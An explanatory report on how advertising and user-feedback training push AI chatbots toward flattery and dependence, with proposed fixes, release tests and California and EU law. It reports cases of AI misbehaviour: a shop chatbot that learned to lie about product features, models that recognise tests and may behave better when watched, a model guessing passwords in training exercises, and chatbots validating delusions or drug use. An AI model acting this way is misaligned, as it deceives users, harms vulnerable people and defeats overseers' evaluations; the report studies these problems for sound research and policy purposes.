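Meta uses typed and spoken conversations with its chatbot to choose ads, except on topics it lists as sensitive. A chat about a hiking holiday, for example, can lead to an ad for boots on Instagram. Meta does not do this in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Zoltan found no setting that turns it off elsewhere, though people can exclude WhatsApp by not linking it to their other Meta accounts. The conversations are valuable to Meta for what they reveal about people, so Meta has a reason to want a chatbot that people confide in, even if each chat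 is short.

Google's position on ads in Gemini has changed quickly. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI lab Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for them and that ad-free assistants build trust, according to TechRadar's *'We don’t have any plans to do ads at the moment'*. By April, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, was open to them and said that ad formats that worked in AI Mode could move to Gemini, according to Android Authority's *Gemini’s clean chat interface may not stay ad-free for long* (2026).

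*Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a Google DeepMind job advert for someone to develop systems that look for commercial opportunities in users' conversations. Google has not set a launch date for the ads. One likely motive is that AI searches earn Google less than traditional ones. DeepMind also trains the Gemini models, so the people designing the ads may work close to those who decide what counts as a good answer. However, the advert doesn't show that ads will affect training.

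According to Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search…* (2026), Google clarified in October that it may also personalise ads with information from Gmail, Drive and Photos if the user has connected them to its AI search.

Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. *Claude is a space to think* argues that ads would be incompatible with an assistant that acts unambiguously in its users' interests. Slashdot's *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free* reports that the company also feared ads would shift its attention from usefulness to engagement.

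The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions. It took in $11.6 billion in the quarter to June 2026, against OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. Subscriptions still give Anthropic a reason to make Claude agreeable. Anthropic is also exploring having Claude handle purchases at a user's request, which would create a conflict of interest if sellers paid Anthropic a commission.

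### What ChatGPT's advertisers pay for

People often assume that advertising rewards time and attention. This is true when advertisers pay for views, but they can also pay OpenAI for clicks or for conversions such as purchases, according to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. By August 2026 most campaigns bid for clicks or outcomes, OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). For those campaigns:

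$$\text{ad revenue} = m \times s \times k \times b$$

Here $m$ is the number of messages, $s$ is the share of answers that carry an ad, $k$ is the chance that the user clicks or buys, and $b$ is what the advertiser pays for that click or purchase. A longer conversation raises $m$, but it earns nothing extra if the added messages give OpenAI no chance to show an ad. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that about 26% of ChatGPT's answers carried an ad in August, according to Asianet Newsable. The ads appeared when people seemed to want to buy something. At 26%, each ad has to cover the cost of nearly four answers.

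OpenAI's rules also keep ads away from some of the conversations where dependence is most likely. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company ruled out ads near the topics of health, mental health and politics. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* reports that OpenAI later described controls to keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable prompts. The definition of personal vulnerability in OpenAI's *Ad policies* includes grief, loneliness, relationship distress and serious financial hardship.

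If these controls work, OpenAI earns nothing from ads during the hour that the man who can't sleep spends chatting at one in the morning, but it still pays to generate the answers. If the habit brings him back the next day to ask which blackout curtains to buy, that answer can carry an ad. This kind of advertising gives OpenAI a stronger reason to want frequent visits than long ones, as does its target for daily users.

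The January principles include promises not to optimise for time spent and not to let ads influence answers. In the formula, the first limits attempts to raise $m$, and the second limits attempts to raise $k$ by making an answer more favourable to a product. Neither clearly covers a chatbot that gets people to reveal what they might want to buy. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a custom language model that works out what the user wants over several turns and then runs an auction among advertisers. If ChatGPT asks someone planning a new kitchen about their budget, the question may improve both its advice and the choice of ad.

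OpenAI also learns what people do after they click an ad. Advertisers send it information about purchases and can put its measurement code on their websites. When Zoltan's site tested American telehealth companies, this code sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction. OpenAI says advertisers never see users' chats, except messages users choose to send them through an ad.

For now, ads earn OpenAI little per user. At the end of August they were bringing in $1 billion a year, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so that was less than $1 per user per year. The figure is higher for the people who see ads. A Plus subscriber in the US pays $240 a year, so OpenAI would lose money if ads drove away one potential subscriber for every 200 or so users.

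That could change if OpenAI gets close to its targets, which Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gives as $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Even if ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from the 1.2 billion it had in October, OpenAI would have to earn about $42 from each of them to meet the 2030 target, more than 40 times the August figure. An analyst quoted in EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate puts its 2026 target within closer reach* expected OpenAI to miss its goals.

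### Hitzig's warning

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had helped shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned on the Monday the ad tests began, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In a New York Times essay republished by DT Next, she expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but was concerned that ad revenue would give the company strong reasons to override them later, while it held an unusually candid record of people's fears, beliefs and relationships. She did not object to advertising as such.

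Her main precedent was Facebook, which once promised that users would control their data and vote on policy changes, but later dropped the votes. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, found that privacy changes Facebook had presented as giving users more control had made private information public.

OpenAI's later posts about advertising don't mention the essay. In March 2026 the company reported that the tests had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures. Asad Awan, who leads its advertising business, has also defended the ads in general terms. According to Search Engine Land, OpenAI would prioritise usefulness and relevance over volume in the early tests. None of this addresses Hitzig's prediction, which was about what would happen once OpenAI relied on the money.

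The ads have changed somewhat since then. In August OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users, and in October it announced a test of image ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating a picture. It still promises to label ads and keep them separate from answers. These changes fit Hitzig's prediction of gradual erosion, but they also fit OpenAI's statement in January that it would develop new formats.

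Hitzig suggested funding free access in other ways. For example, a property website that once paid people to write listings and now uses AI could pay a surcharge that subsidises free users. The developer would then have no direct reason to prolong free conversations, though it might have a reason to make the free version worse. She also proposed keeping ads but giving an independent board binding power over how personal data is used, or having a trust or cooperative control the data.

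### How far the comparison with social media goes

The comparison with social media fits Meta best. About 98% of its revenue comes from ads, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*, and it shows those ads in the same apps where many people use its chatbot. For OpenAI, Asianet Newsable puts the share at about 2.5%, based on total revenue of $40 billion a year. Using the June quarter's revenue instead would give nearly 4%. Either way, ads are a small enough share that OpenAI can still put subscribers and business customers ahead of advertisers.

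Running costs also make long, aimless conversations less attractive to a chatbot developer. The developer pays to generate every reply, whereas a social network mostly shows posts that its users wrote for free, so another hour of scrolling costs it little. Running costs matter less as computing gets cheaper or ads become more valuable.

Leaving a chatbot is also easier than leaving a social network. Someone unhappy with ChatGPT can put the same question to Gemini or Claude straight away, without losing touch with friends as they might by leaving Facebook. Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust and revenue* suggests that intrusive ads could damage confidence in a chatbot faster than in a social network, because people use chatbots for specific tasks and in a more intimate setting. But a chatbot that remembers details from a year of someone's life is harder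 to replace, and the protests over GPT-4o showed how attached some people become to one model.

Most users may not leave over ads. In a Forrester survey cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented Archive of Human Candor Is Dangerous*, 83% of people said they would keep using free ChatGPT if it had ads. This suggests they would tolerate ads they can see, but it is weak evidence of how they would react if a model began to encourage shopping slightly more, because they might not notice. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people often described a sycophantic chatbot as objective.

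A chatbot developer such as OpenAI trains the model that writes the answers, whereas a social network such as Facebook mostly chooses which of other people's posts to show. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model's answers if its developer had trained it to earn advertising revenue. Commercial influence on a feed can appear as a promoted post, but in a chatbot it could affect the tone of an answer or which options the answer leaves out.

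### Whether revenue has changed training

There is no good public evidence that a developer has trained its models differently because it changed how it earns money. Neither Hitzig nor the NYU centre presents any. The closest case is Chai Research's work to raise revenue and screen time, but Chai had already trained its models for engagement for years, so its case doesn't show that a new source of revenue changed its methods.

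OpenAI's history suggests that a company can have an incentive to favour models that bring users back even without advertising. It released the sycophantic GPT-4o updates in spring 2025, about ten months before ChatGPT had any ads. OpenAI relied on subscriptions, business customers and investors, but still chose a model partly because people came back to it more often. Advertising could strengthen that incentive, but removing ads would not be enough to prevent the same mistake.

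Outsiders could test for some kinds of advertising influence by putting the same shopping questions to free and paid accounts and checking whether the free answers favour advertisers. This test would miss a change in training if both accounts used the same model. Comparing models from before and after February 2026 could reveal a growing tendency to recommend purchases, but developers change so much between models that the cause would be hard to identify.

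The most useful evidence would be the list of measures OpenAI uses to compare candidate models in live tests. If the list included ad clicks or revenue per user, advertising could influence which model OpenAI released without being part of the training reward. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, but its advertising principles don't specify whether ad revenue counts when it chooses a model.

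## Ways to learn from users without rewarding flattery or dependence

A developer could wait a week and then ask the man who can't sleep whether the advice worked, instead of asking him to rate it the night he gets it. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, the developer follows up on one in a thousand, and 5% of people answer. That would yield 5,000 answers a day, and after 20 days the developer would have as many answers as the hearts Meta used to train its reward model. A company with a million conversations a day would need more than five years at the same rate, so it would have to follow up on a much larger share of them.

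Delayed answers are biased too, because someone who got terrible advice may have stopped using the chatbot and never see the question. A single answer is also weak evidence, since sleep improves or worsens for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Random assignment would even out these differences across thousands of users.

### Simulating what happens next

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to simulate what happens after the user acts on the advice, so they don't have to wait for the real outcome. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

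People who rate a chat as it ends are partly rating what they expect to happen next, and the chatbot can influence those expectations. If $U(s)$ is how well things turn out for the user in situation $s$, the two kinds of rating are roughly:

$$\text{immediate} \approx \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad \text{hindsight} \approx \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\,[U(s)]$$

Here $b$ is what the user believes about the situation after the chat, and $w$ is what the simulator predicts without access to the chatbot's claims. A chatbot can raise the immediate rating by making $b$ too optimistic, but its words have no effect on $w$. It can still earn reward for good advice because its words affect what the user decides to do.

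The main experiment used an online shop:

1. A simulated customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them.
2. The customer talks to the chatbot, then buys one of the products or leaves.
3. The simulator reveals the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K resolution.
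4. A language model playing the customer compares two such visits and picks the better one. The chatbot trains on 10,000 of these choices.

Liang and colleagues scored each visit by its true value to the customer. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable one was available for $400 scores 0.8.

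When the simulated customers rated the chat before learning the outcome, training raised their satisfaction, but the true value fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Satisfaction and true value rose together when the customers rated the chat after learning the outcome. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on courses.

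The researchers then tested models trained each way with 200 real people. Buyers could return the product once they knew whether it was suitable, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating after the chat (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

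People rated the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. A developer that collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

A shop is easy to simulate because a product either has 8K resolution or doesn't. The effect of a month of nightly conversations on someone's friendships would be hard to predict, and Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. The chatbot also learns the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that whisky improves sleep, training will reward the chatbot for recommending it. The method removes the incentive to mislead the user, but the developer still needs a simulator that is mostly right.

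### Asking people what they want more of

Social networks have looked for alternatives to engagement as a signal for longer than chatbot developers have. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarises a day-long workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven platforms and several academics. They concluded that signals other than engagement had a lot of unused potential for platforms and society, but were hard to use at scale because the data are often scarce or poor and the trade-offs are complex. These conclusions draw on the participants' experience, and the participants were probably already sympathetic to using such signals.

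One way to find out what people want is to make them choose. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults spent a minute scrolling through a mock feed of eight posts. They then divided ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. The researchers recorded a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that type of content one coin or none.

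The limited budget makes people weigh honesty, warmth and brevity against each other, whereas most would say yes to all three if a survey asked about each separately. A developer could ask the sleepless man to divide ten coins between a brief practical reply, a long friendly chat and a suggestion to see a doctor, then compare his answer with what he does at one in the morning.

However, the cutoff of one coin is fairly generous. An even split gives each post 1.25 coins, so a person with no strong preferences would have to give most posts just one. If that person had also clicked on a low-quality story, the researchers might have recorded a conflict between what the person did and what the person wanted when there was none.

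### Limiting what approval can earn

A developer can also use feedback to find faults, rather than as a score to maximise. If many people give a thumbs-down to replies about train times, staff can look for the cause, fix it and add a test, without rewarding the model for its ratings. OpenAI does something like this with its safety benchmarks, which it builds from difficult real conversations that its existing models handled badly. Low ratings may also be more informative than high ones, as they were in Chai's experiments with star ratings. But people seldom complain about flattery they haven't noticed, so this approach will miss much of it.

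Giving approval a small weight in the reward may not be enough of a precaution, as Meta's experiment with hearts shows. With a weight of 0.1, the chatbot gained about a third as many extra hearts as it did with 0.3, but the increase in its overuse of "bye" was more than 60% as large. Saying goodbye barely lowers the model's other rewards, so even a small weight was enough to encourage it. A low weight is likely to discourage tricks like this less than it discourages real improvements that lower the other rewards more.

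A cap works differently. The developer can stop rewarding approval beyond some level $c$:

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} + w \min(r_{\text{user}},\, c)$$

If the cap $c$ is set to the approval that a good, plain answer usually gets, adding flattery to such an answer earns no extra reward. The model could still use flattery to raise a bad answer's approval to the cap, so the quality score has to be good enough to detect bad answers.

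### Correcting a taste for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction. They derive the model that stays as close as possible to the normally trained one, on condition that it is no more sycophantic than the model was before training. Because the condition concerns only the share of answers that endorse a user's mistake, the solution scales down the probability of every endorsement by the same factor. This is equivalent to subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each endorsement. In the earlier example, where people preferred the endorsement 62% of the time, the penalty is:

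$$\ln\frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 0.49 \text{ points}$$

The penalty exactly cancels people's preference for agreement, so the share of endorsements stays at its original 20%. Training can still make corrections clearer or kinder, because the penalty doesn't change how one correction compares with another.

The correction leaves the original 20% in place, which is a problem if the model was already sycophantic. It also works only if the developer can tell which answers endorse a user's mistake.

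Experiments on existing reward models show how much that second requirement matters. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added a user's suggested answer to each question and tested whether reward models preferred replies that agreed with it. When the suggestion was wrong, every model tested still favoured agreement more than 24% of the time, and two did so 58% and 63% of the time. Intervening in the models' internal activity couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems, apparently because the models represent agreement and useful qualities in overlapping ways.

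A blunt correction can easily do more harm than good. For example, users' suggestions might be right 80% of the time, and a correction might cut a reward model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 24% to 12% but also lower its agreement with right ones from 90% to 80%. The reward model would then make the wrong choice in about 18% of cases, up from 13%. For maths or code, a developer can avoid this trade-off by checking who is right. Checking is much harder when a user describes a quarrel with their sister, because the chatbot has heard only one side.

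### Tests that could stop a release

Anthropic now measures sycophancy before each major release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions in which other Claude models played the user, often over several conversations. A Claude model scored each session on several dozen traits, including encouragement of delusions and sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition. The audit also measured whether the model supported the user's autonomy and whether its behaviour was good for the user.

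Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier models, but it was less warm than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and more often a "wet blanket", Anthropic's term for a discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. Anthropic reported a similar pattern for Claude Sonnet 5, which was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more wet-blanket replies. Two releases can't prove that reducing sycophancy causes this tone. But a developer that tested only for flattery could end up with a chatbot that scolds people, and users might reasonably prefer one that flatters them.

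OpenAI tests for dependence more directly, using an emotional reliance test it introduced in October 2025. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes the test as checking replies against OpenAI's policies on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. A language model grades the replies. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a version for users under 18, on which Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built that version from hard cases, so the score doesn't show how often problems occur in ordinary use.

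The reliance test measures only what the model writes, so it can't show whether anyone becomes dependent on the model. Even if a hundred friendly replies each comply with the policy, together they might make the man so attached that he stays awake until two every night.

A model with a high pass rate for single replies can still fail in many long conversations. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. If failures were independent, 63% of conversations with 100 responses would contain at least one failure ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so fewer conversations would be affected, but each of those would contain more failures on average.

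Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London tested five models over whole conversations with "Lee", a simulated user whose curiosity about whether reality is a simulation grows into delusion over 116 turns. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*, the team rated only Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant low-risk. GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast reinforced the delusions, and Grok praised Lee's readiness for suicide. Luke Nicholls, who led the team, attributed the differences between models to engineering and alignment choices. The test used only one simulated user, but differences this large suggest that developers can do a lot to stop models from reinforcing delusions.

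Tests also need to match the product people use. In a passage Willison quotes, OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that users' saved memories had in some cases made the effects of sycophancy worse. Tests run on accounts with no saved memories would miss this.

None of these tests protects users if the developer can override a bad result because a live experiment went well, as OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such problems, and it already uses blocking tests for another purpose. Because of GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, it introduced alignment tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it widely. A sycophancy test could work in the same way if the company fixed the pass mark before seeing how popular the model was.

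### When the model recognises the test

A model might flatter real users and behave well only when something suggests it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's audit scenarios, Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It refused to make major decisions for the user and kept encouraging them to talk to other people and a therapist. The conversation never mentioned a test, but when Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, the output included phrases such as "reward-model scoring example". The activity came from an early version of the model, and such translations may be inaccurate, so this isn't proof that the model would have treated a real person differently.

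The problem appears to be growing. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Internal analysis linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (figures from Anthropic's report, cited in cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra (thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

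These figures don't show whether awareness makes the models look better than they are. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic had found only modest effects on behaviour. A developer could measure the effect on sycophancy by running the same conversations with and without the details that reveal a test, or by strengthening and weakening the internal signs of awareness. Until developers publish such measurements, low sycophancy scores are better evidence of how models behave in tests than of how they treat users.

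### Comparison groups that last for months

A developer could check how a newer or more personable chatbot affects people by keeping a small, randomly chosen group on an older or less personable version for several months while everyone else gets the new one. It could then compare how well the two groups slept, how lonely they felt and whether they thought their time with the chatbot was well spent. Duration matters because the effects can change over time. In a four-week trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, the friendly models lost much of their extra appeal while people's attachment to them grew.

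The groups needn't be large. To detect a difference of one point on a 100-point well-being scale with a standard deviation of 20, a developer would need about 6,300 answers per group (for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level). If one person in ten answered the survey, the developer would need two groups of 63,000, which together are about one in 8,000 users of a chatbot with a billion.

The difficulties are mostly practical. Developers release new models every few weeks, so the comparison version soon becomes outdated, and its users miss improvements in safety and coding. Some of them will switch to a rival, and those who leave may be the people the chatbot served worst, so the developer would have to survey them as well as those who stayed. To avoid using an outdated model, the developer could give both groups the same one and vary only its warmth, but this would test just one part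 of its behaviour.

### What written principles leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic both oppose flattery and unhealthy dependence in the documents they publish on how their models should behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to help users rather than flatter them. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI's models should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with them. OpenAI also trains them not to engage in romantic role-play with under-18s and not to present themselves as a substitute for real relationships.

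In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to encourage more engagement or reliance than is in a person's interest. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming.

OpenAI's rule is easier to check than Anthropic's standard because a grader can look for replies that discourage a user from seeing friends. But the sleepless man's chatbot could follow that rule and still keep him up every night. Anthropic's standard covers his case, but Claude has to guess what he would think on reflection, and a grader has to guess whether Claude was right.

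Neither document states how much weight each principle has in training. OpenAI explained in 2025 that it starts from the principles in its Model Spec and teaches its models to apply them partly with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It was following that process when it trained the flattering GPT-4o update. The same written principles can favour honesty or flattery, depending on how much user ratings count. For example, a grader applying the principles could score an honest correction one point above a flattering answer, while users score the flattering answer three points higher. If the grader's scores have a weight of 0.8 and the users' 0.2, the correction scores 0.2 points higher overall. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

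Rewards can also contradict the principles by accident. Anthropic trains Claude to follow its constitution, but while training Mythos 5.1 it found that some exercises rewarded destructive behaviour. In a few, the model faced a login screen but had no password, so it could earn a reward by guessing one. Anthropic then checked all its computer-use exercises and found that around half encouraged cheating or left room for it. It removed those from future training until it could fix them. Although this case didn't involve flattery, it shows that a developer may not know everything it is rewarding unless it checks.

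### Counting problems without reading the chats

Developers can learn about flattery and dependence from real conversations without training on them. Anthropic did this in *Who's in Charge?* by having Claude models label the chats and counting the results. Such a system can also hide any category with too few conversations, since a label such as "beekeeper in a small town seeking a divorce" might identify someone.

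A developer can protect people further by adding random noise to each total. Under differential privacy, the standard mathematical form of this idea, including or removing any one conversation can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, or about 10% when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. For a simple count, the usual method at that setting adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14, which would hardly affect a total of 76,000 risky conversations. But the guarantee covers only the published totals. The company still holds the conversations, and the method doesn't prevent it from using the same system to count which replies bring people back.

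Rare problems are also hard to count accurately. At the rate of severe potential to distort reality found in Anthropic's study, a million conversations would contain about 760 cases. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other conversations would flag 684 real cases and about 10,000 false ones, so about 94% of its flags would be false alarms. A developer comparing two models could mistake a small change in false alarms for a change in harm. To check, someone would have to read a sample of the flagged conversations, including some of the most private ones on the service.

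## What law and oversight can reach

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to run checks like these. The law sets firmer limits on which conversations they may use for training and, in California, on what a chatbot may say to a child. It hardly limits what developers choose to reward or which version they release.

### Legal grounds for training on chats

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a developer needs a legal basis to train on conversations that contain personal data. One basis is consent, which has to be informed, specific and expressed through a clear action, so leaving a default setting switched on doesn't count. A developer that trains by default usually has to rely on its "legitimate interest" instead, which allows it to use personal data without consent if it has a good enough reason and people's interests don't outweigh that reason.

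The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, explained how this applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A developer has to meet three conditions:

1. Its interest is lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
2. It needs the data. If it could achieve the same purpose with less personal data, or none, it fails.
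3. The interests and rights of the people concerned don't override its own.

The last condition depends partly on what people would reasonably expect, and a line in a privacy policy doesn't prove that they expected training. Regulators may also consider whether a company uses the data only to adjust each person's own service or to change the model for everyone. The man who can't sleep probably expects the chatbot to consider what he said about whisky, but he may not expect his thumbs-up to make its answers warmer for strangers. The EDPB also cites a 2023 case involving Meta, in which the EU's highest court doubted that "product improvement" could justify such large-scale use of people's data, especially children's, but did not rule it out.

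When a company relies on legitimate interest, people have a right to object for reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop processing their data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. The EDPB treats an unconditional opt-out, available before training starts, as a safeguard that goes beyond this right. The main opt-out switches in ChatGPT and Gemini come close to that, but they don't fully cover conversations that users rate.

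The man's account of his insomnia and drinking is probably also health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. A legitimate interest isn't enough to justify using health data, so the developer would need a further ground, such as explicit consent, or would have to filter the data out.

Regulators have enforced some of these rules against companion apps. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million, partly for failing to identify a legal basis for processing users' data.

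A developer that breaks the rules may still be able to keep its model. According to the EDPB, if a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation. The original breach shouldn't make later use unlawful either, though regulators can still penalise the breach itself. This could easily happen with feedback, because training on a million unlawfully used thumbs-up ratings might make a chatbot more flattering without leaving any recoverable trace of the users who gave them.

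### What people don't learn when they agree

A developer can describe almost any training goal as improving its service, so a user could validly consent to training without learning whether the developer rewards the model for correct answers or for getting users to return.

The EDPB expects developers to describe their purpose in some detail. Its examples include the type of model, what it should be able to do, and whether the developer is building it for research or for sale. They don't include the reward or the measures used to decide which version to release.

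A regulator could probably get further by questioning whether the data is necessary for the developer's purpose. If that purpose is accuracy, the developer might struggle to explain why it needs ratings from people who can't judge an answer, since those ratings are poor evidence of whether it is correct. The opinion also notes that an interest can't be legitimate if it is against the law, and mentions the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation as a possible example. A developer that trained a chatbot to manipulate people in a way the ban covers would therefore have trouble justifying its use of their data. The ban is unlikely to cover ordinary efforts to raise retention.

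Data protection law has another limit here. If the man opts out and a million others don't, his data is protected, but he still talks to the model that learned from theirs. Privacy settings also wouldn't stop a developer from training for engagement without using anyone's chats, for example by paying annotators to choose the more engaging of two replies, as Meta did for its characters.

### Changed terms and deleted models

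The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies largely on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 the FTC warned that a company might break the law if it began using people's data for AI training and told them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. When Anthropic switched to training by default in 2025, it told its users and made them choose, so the warning doesn't fit that case well, though the preset toggle may have steered users towards agreeing.

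The FTC has also made companies delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app that had misled users about facial recognition, and required the company to delete the algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, required the company to delete algorithms built on data it had collected illegally from children. Deletion is a much stronger remedy than a fine for a model shaped by feedback, because it removes what the model learned as well as the records. But both settlements concerned the misuse of data rather than what the algorithms were designed to maximise.

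A developer's public promises may give the FTC a way to act on what the developer optimises for. If a company says it doesn't optimise for time spent and then selects models on that measure, the statement could be deceptive. OpenAI has made such a promise about ChatGPT. The risk of a deception claim gives companies a reason to keep their promises narrow, and a developer that promises nothing about engagement avoids that risk.

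### The engagement clause California dropped

California came close to regulating engagement in companion chatbots directly. As it stood in July 2025, SB 243, a bill by state senator Steve Padilla, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent a chatbot from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025). Operators would also have had to prevent it from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does. The committee's example was an unprompted message saying "I miss you". Independent auditors would have checked whether operators complied.

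Neither the engagement duty nor the audits became law. By early September, the summary in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025) still described the bill as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", but the main duties it listed were about disclosure and suicide prevention. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) reproduces the version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed that October. It requires operators to:

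- tell people they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was human;
- maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and from July 2027 report each year how often they referred users to crisis services;
- remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours.

Under these rules, a teenager could chat for two hours and fifty minutes every night without seeing a reminder. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but an operator doesn't violate the law by training its chatbot to keep users talking.

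A second bill, AB 1064, explicitly covered optimisation. According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025), it would have barred operators from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain behaviours. These included "excessive sycophancy", described in the analysis as putting validation of the user ahead of accuracy or the child's safety, and "optimizing engagement" in a way that overrode the bill's safety guardrails.

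Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it might amount to a ban on children using these products. The foreseeability standard supports his concern. A developer whose model flattered a child in one of every 100,000 conversations could foresee that it would happen again, and no developer can rule out such flattery. The bill's opponents, led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), also argued that such judgements are subjective. They gave the example of a seven-year-old who asks about Santa, where a good answer might well respect the child's beliefs.

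The legislature's analyses of both bills illustrate sycophancy with the same exchange, taken from the study by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot urges a recovering addict called Pedro to take methamphetamine. The analyses leave out that the researchers had trained the chatbot on approval from simulated users. The exchange therefore shows what training on approval can produce, not how chatbots on sale in California behaved. That makes it a better argument for the engagement duty that lawmakers dropped than for the reminders they kept.

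### Adam's Law

Newsom signed a stronger law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI publicly supported the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

The full text, on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), replaces AB 1064's impossible standard with a duty to take "reasonable measures", and gives more specific descriptions of what a chatbot must not do with a child. The list includes:

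- "discouraging the child from taking breaks or suggesting the child needs to return frequently";
- "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support";
- "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context";
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship, or expressing romantic interest.

The law also changes the product around the model. By default, a child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, push notifications are off, and the chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation to the next, with some exceptions from age 16. Only a parent can change these settings.

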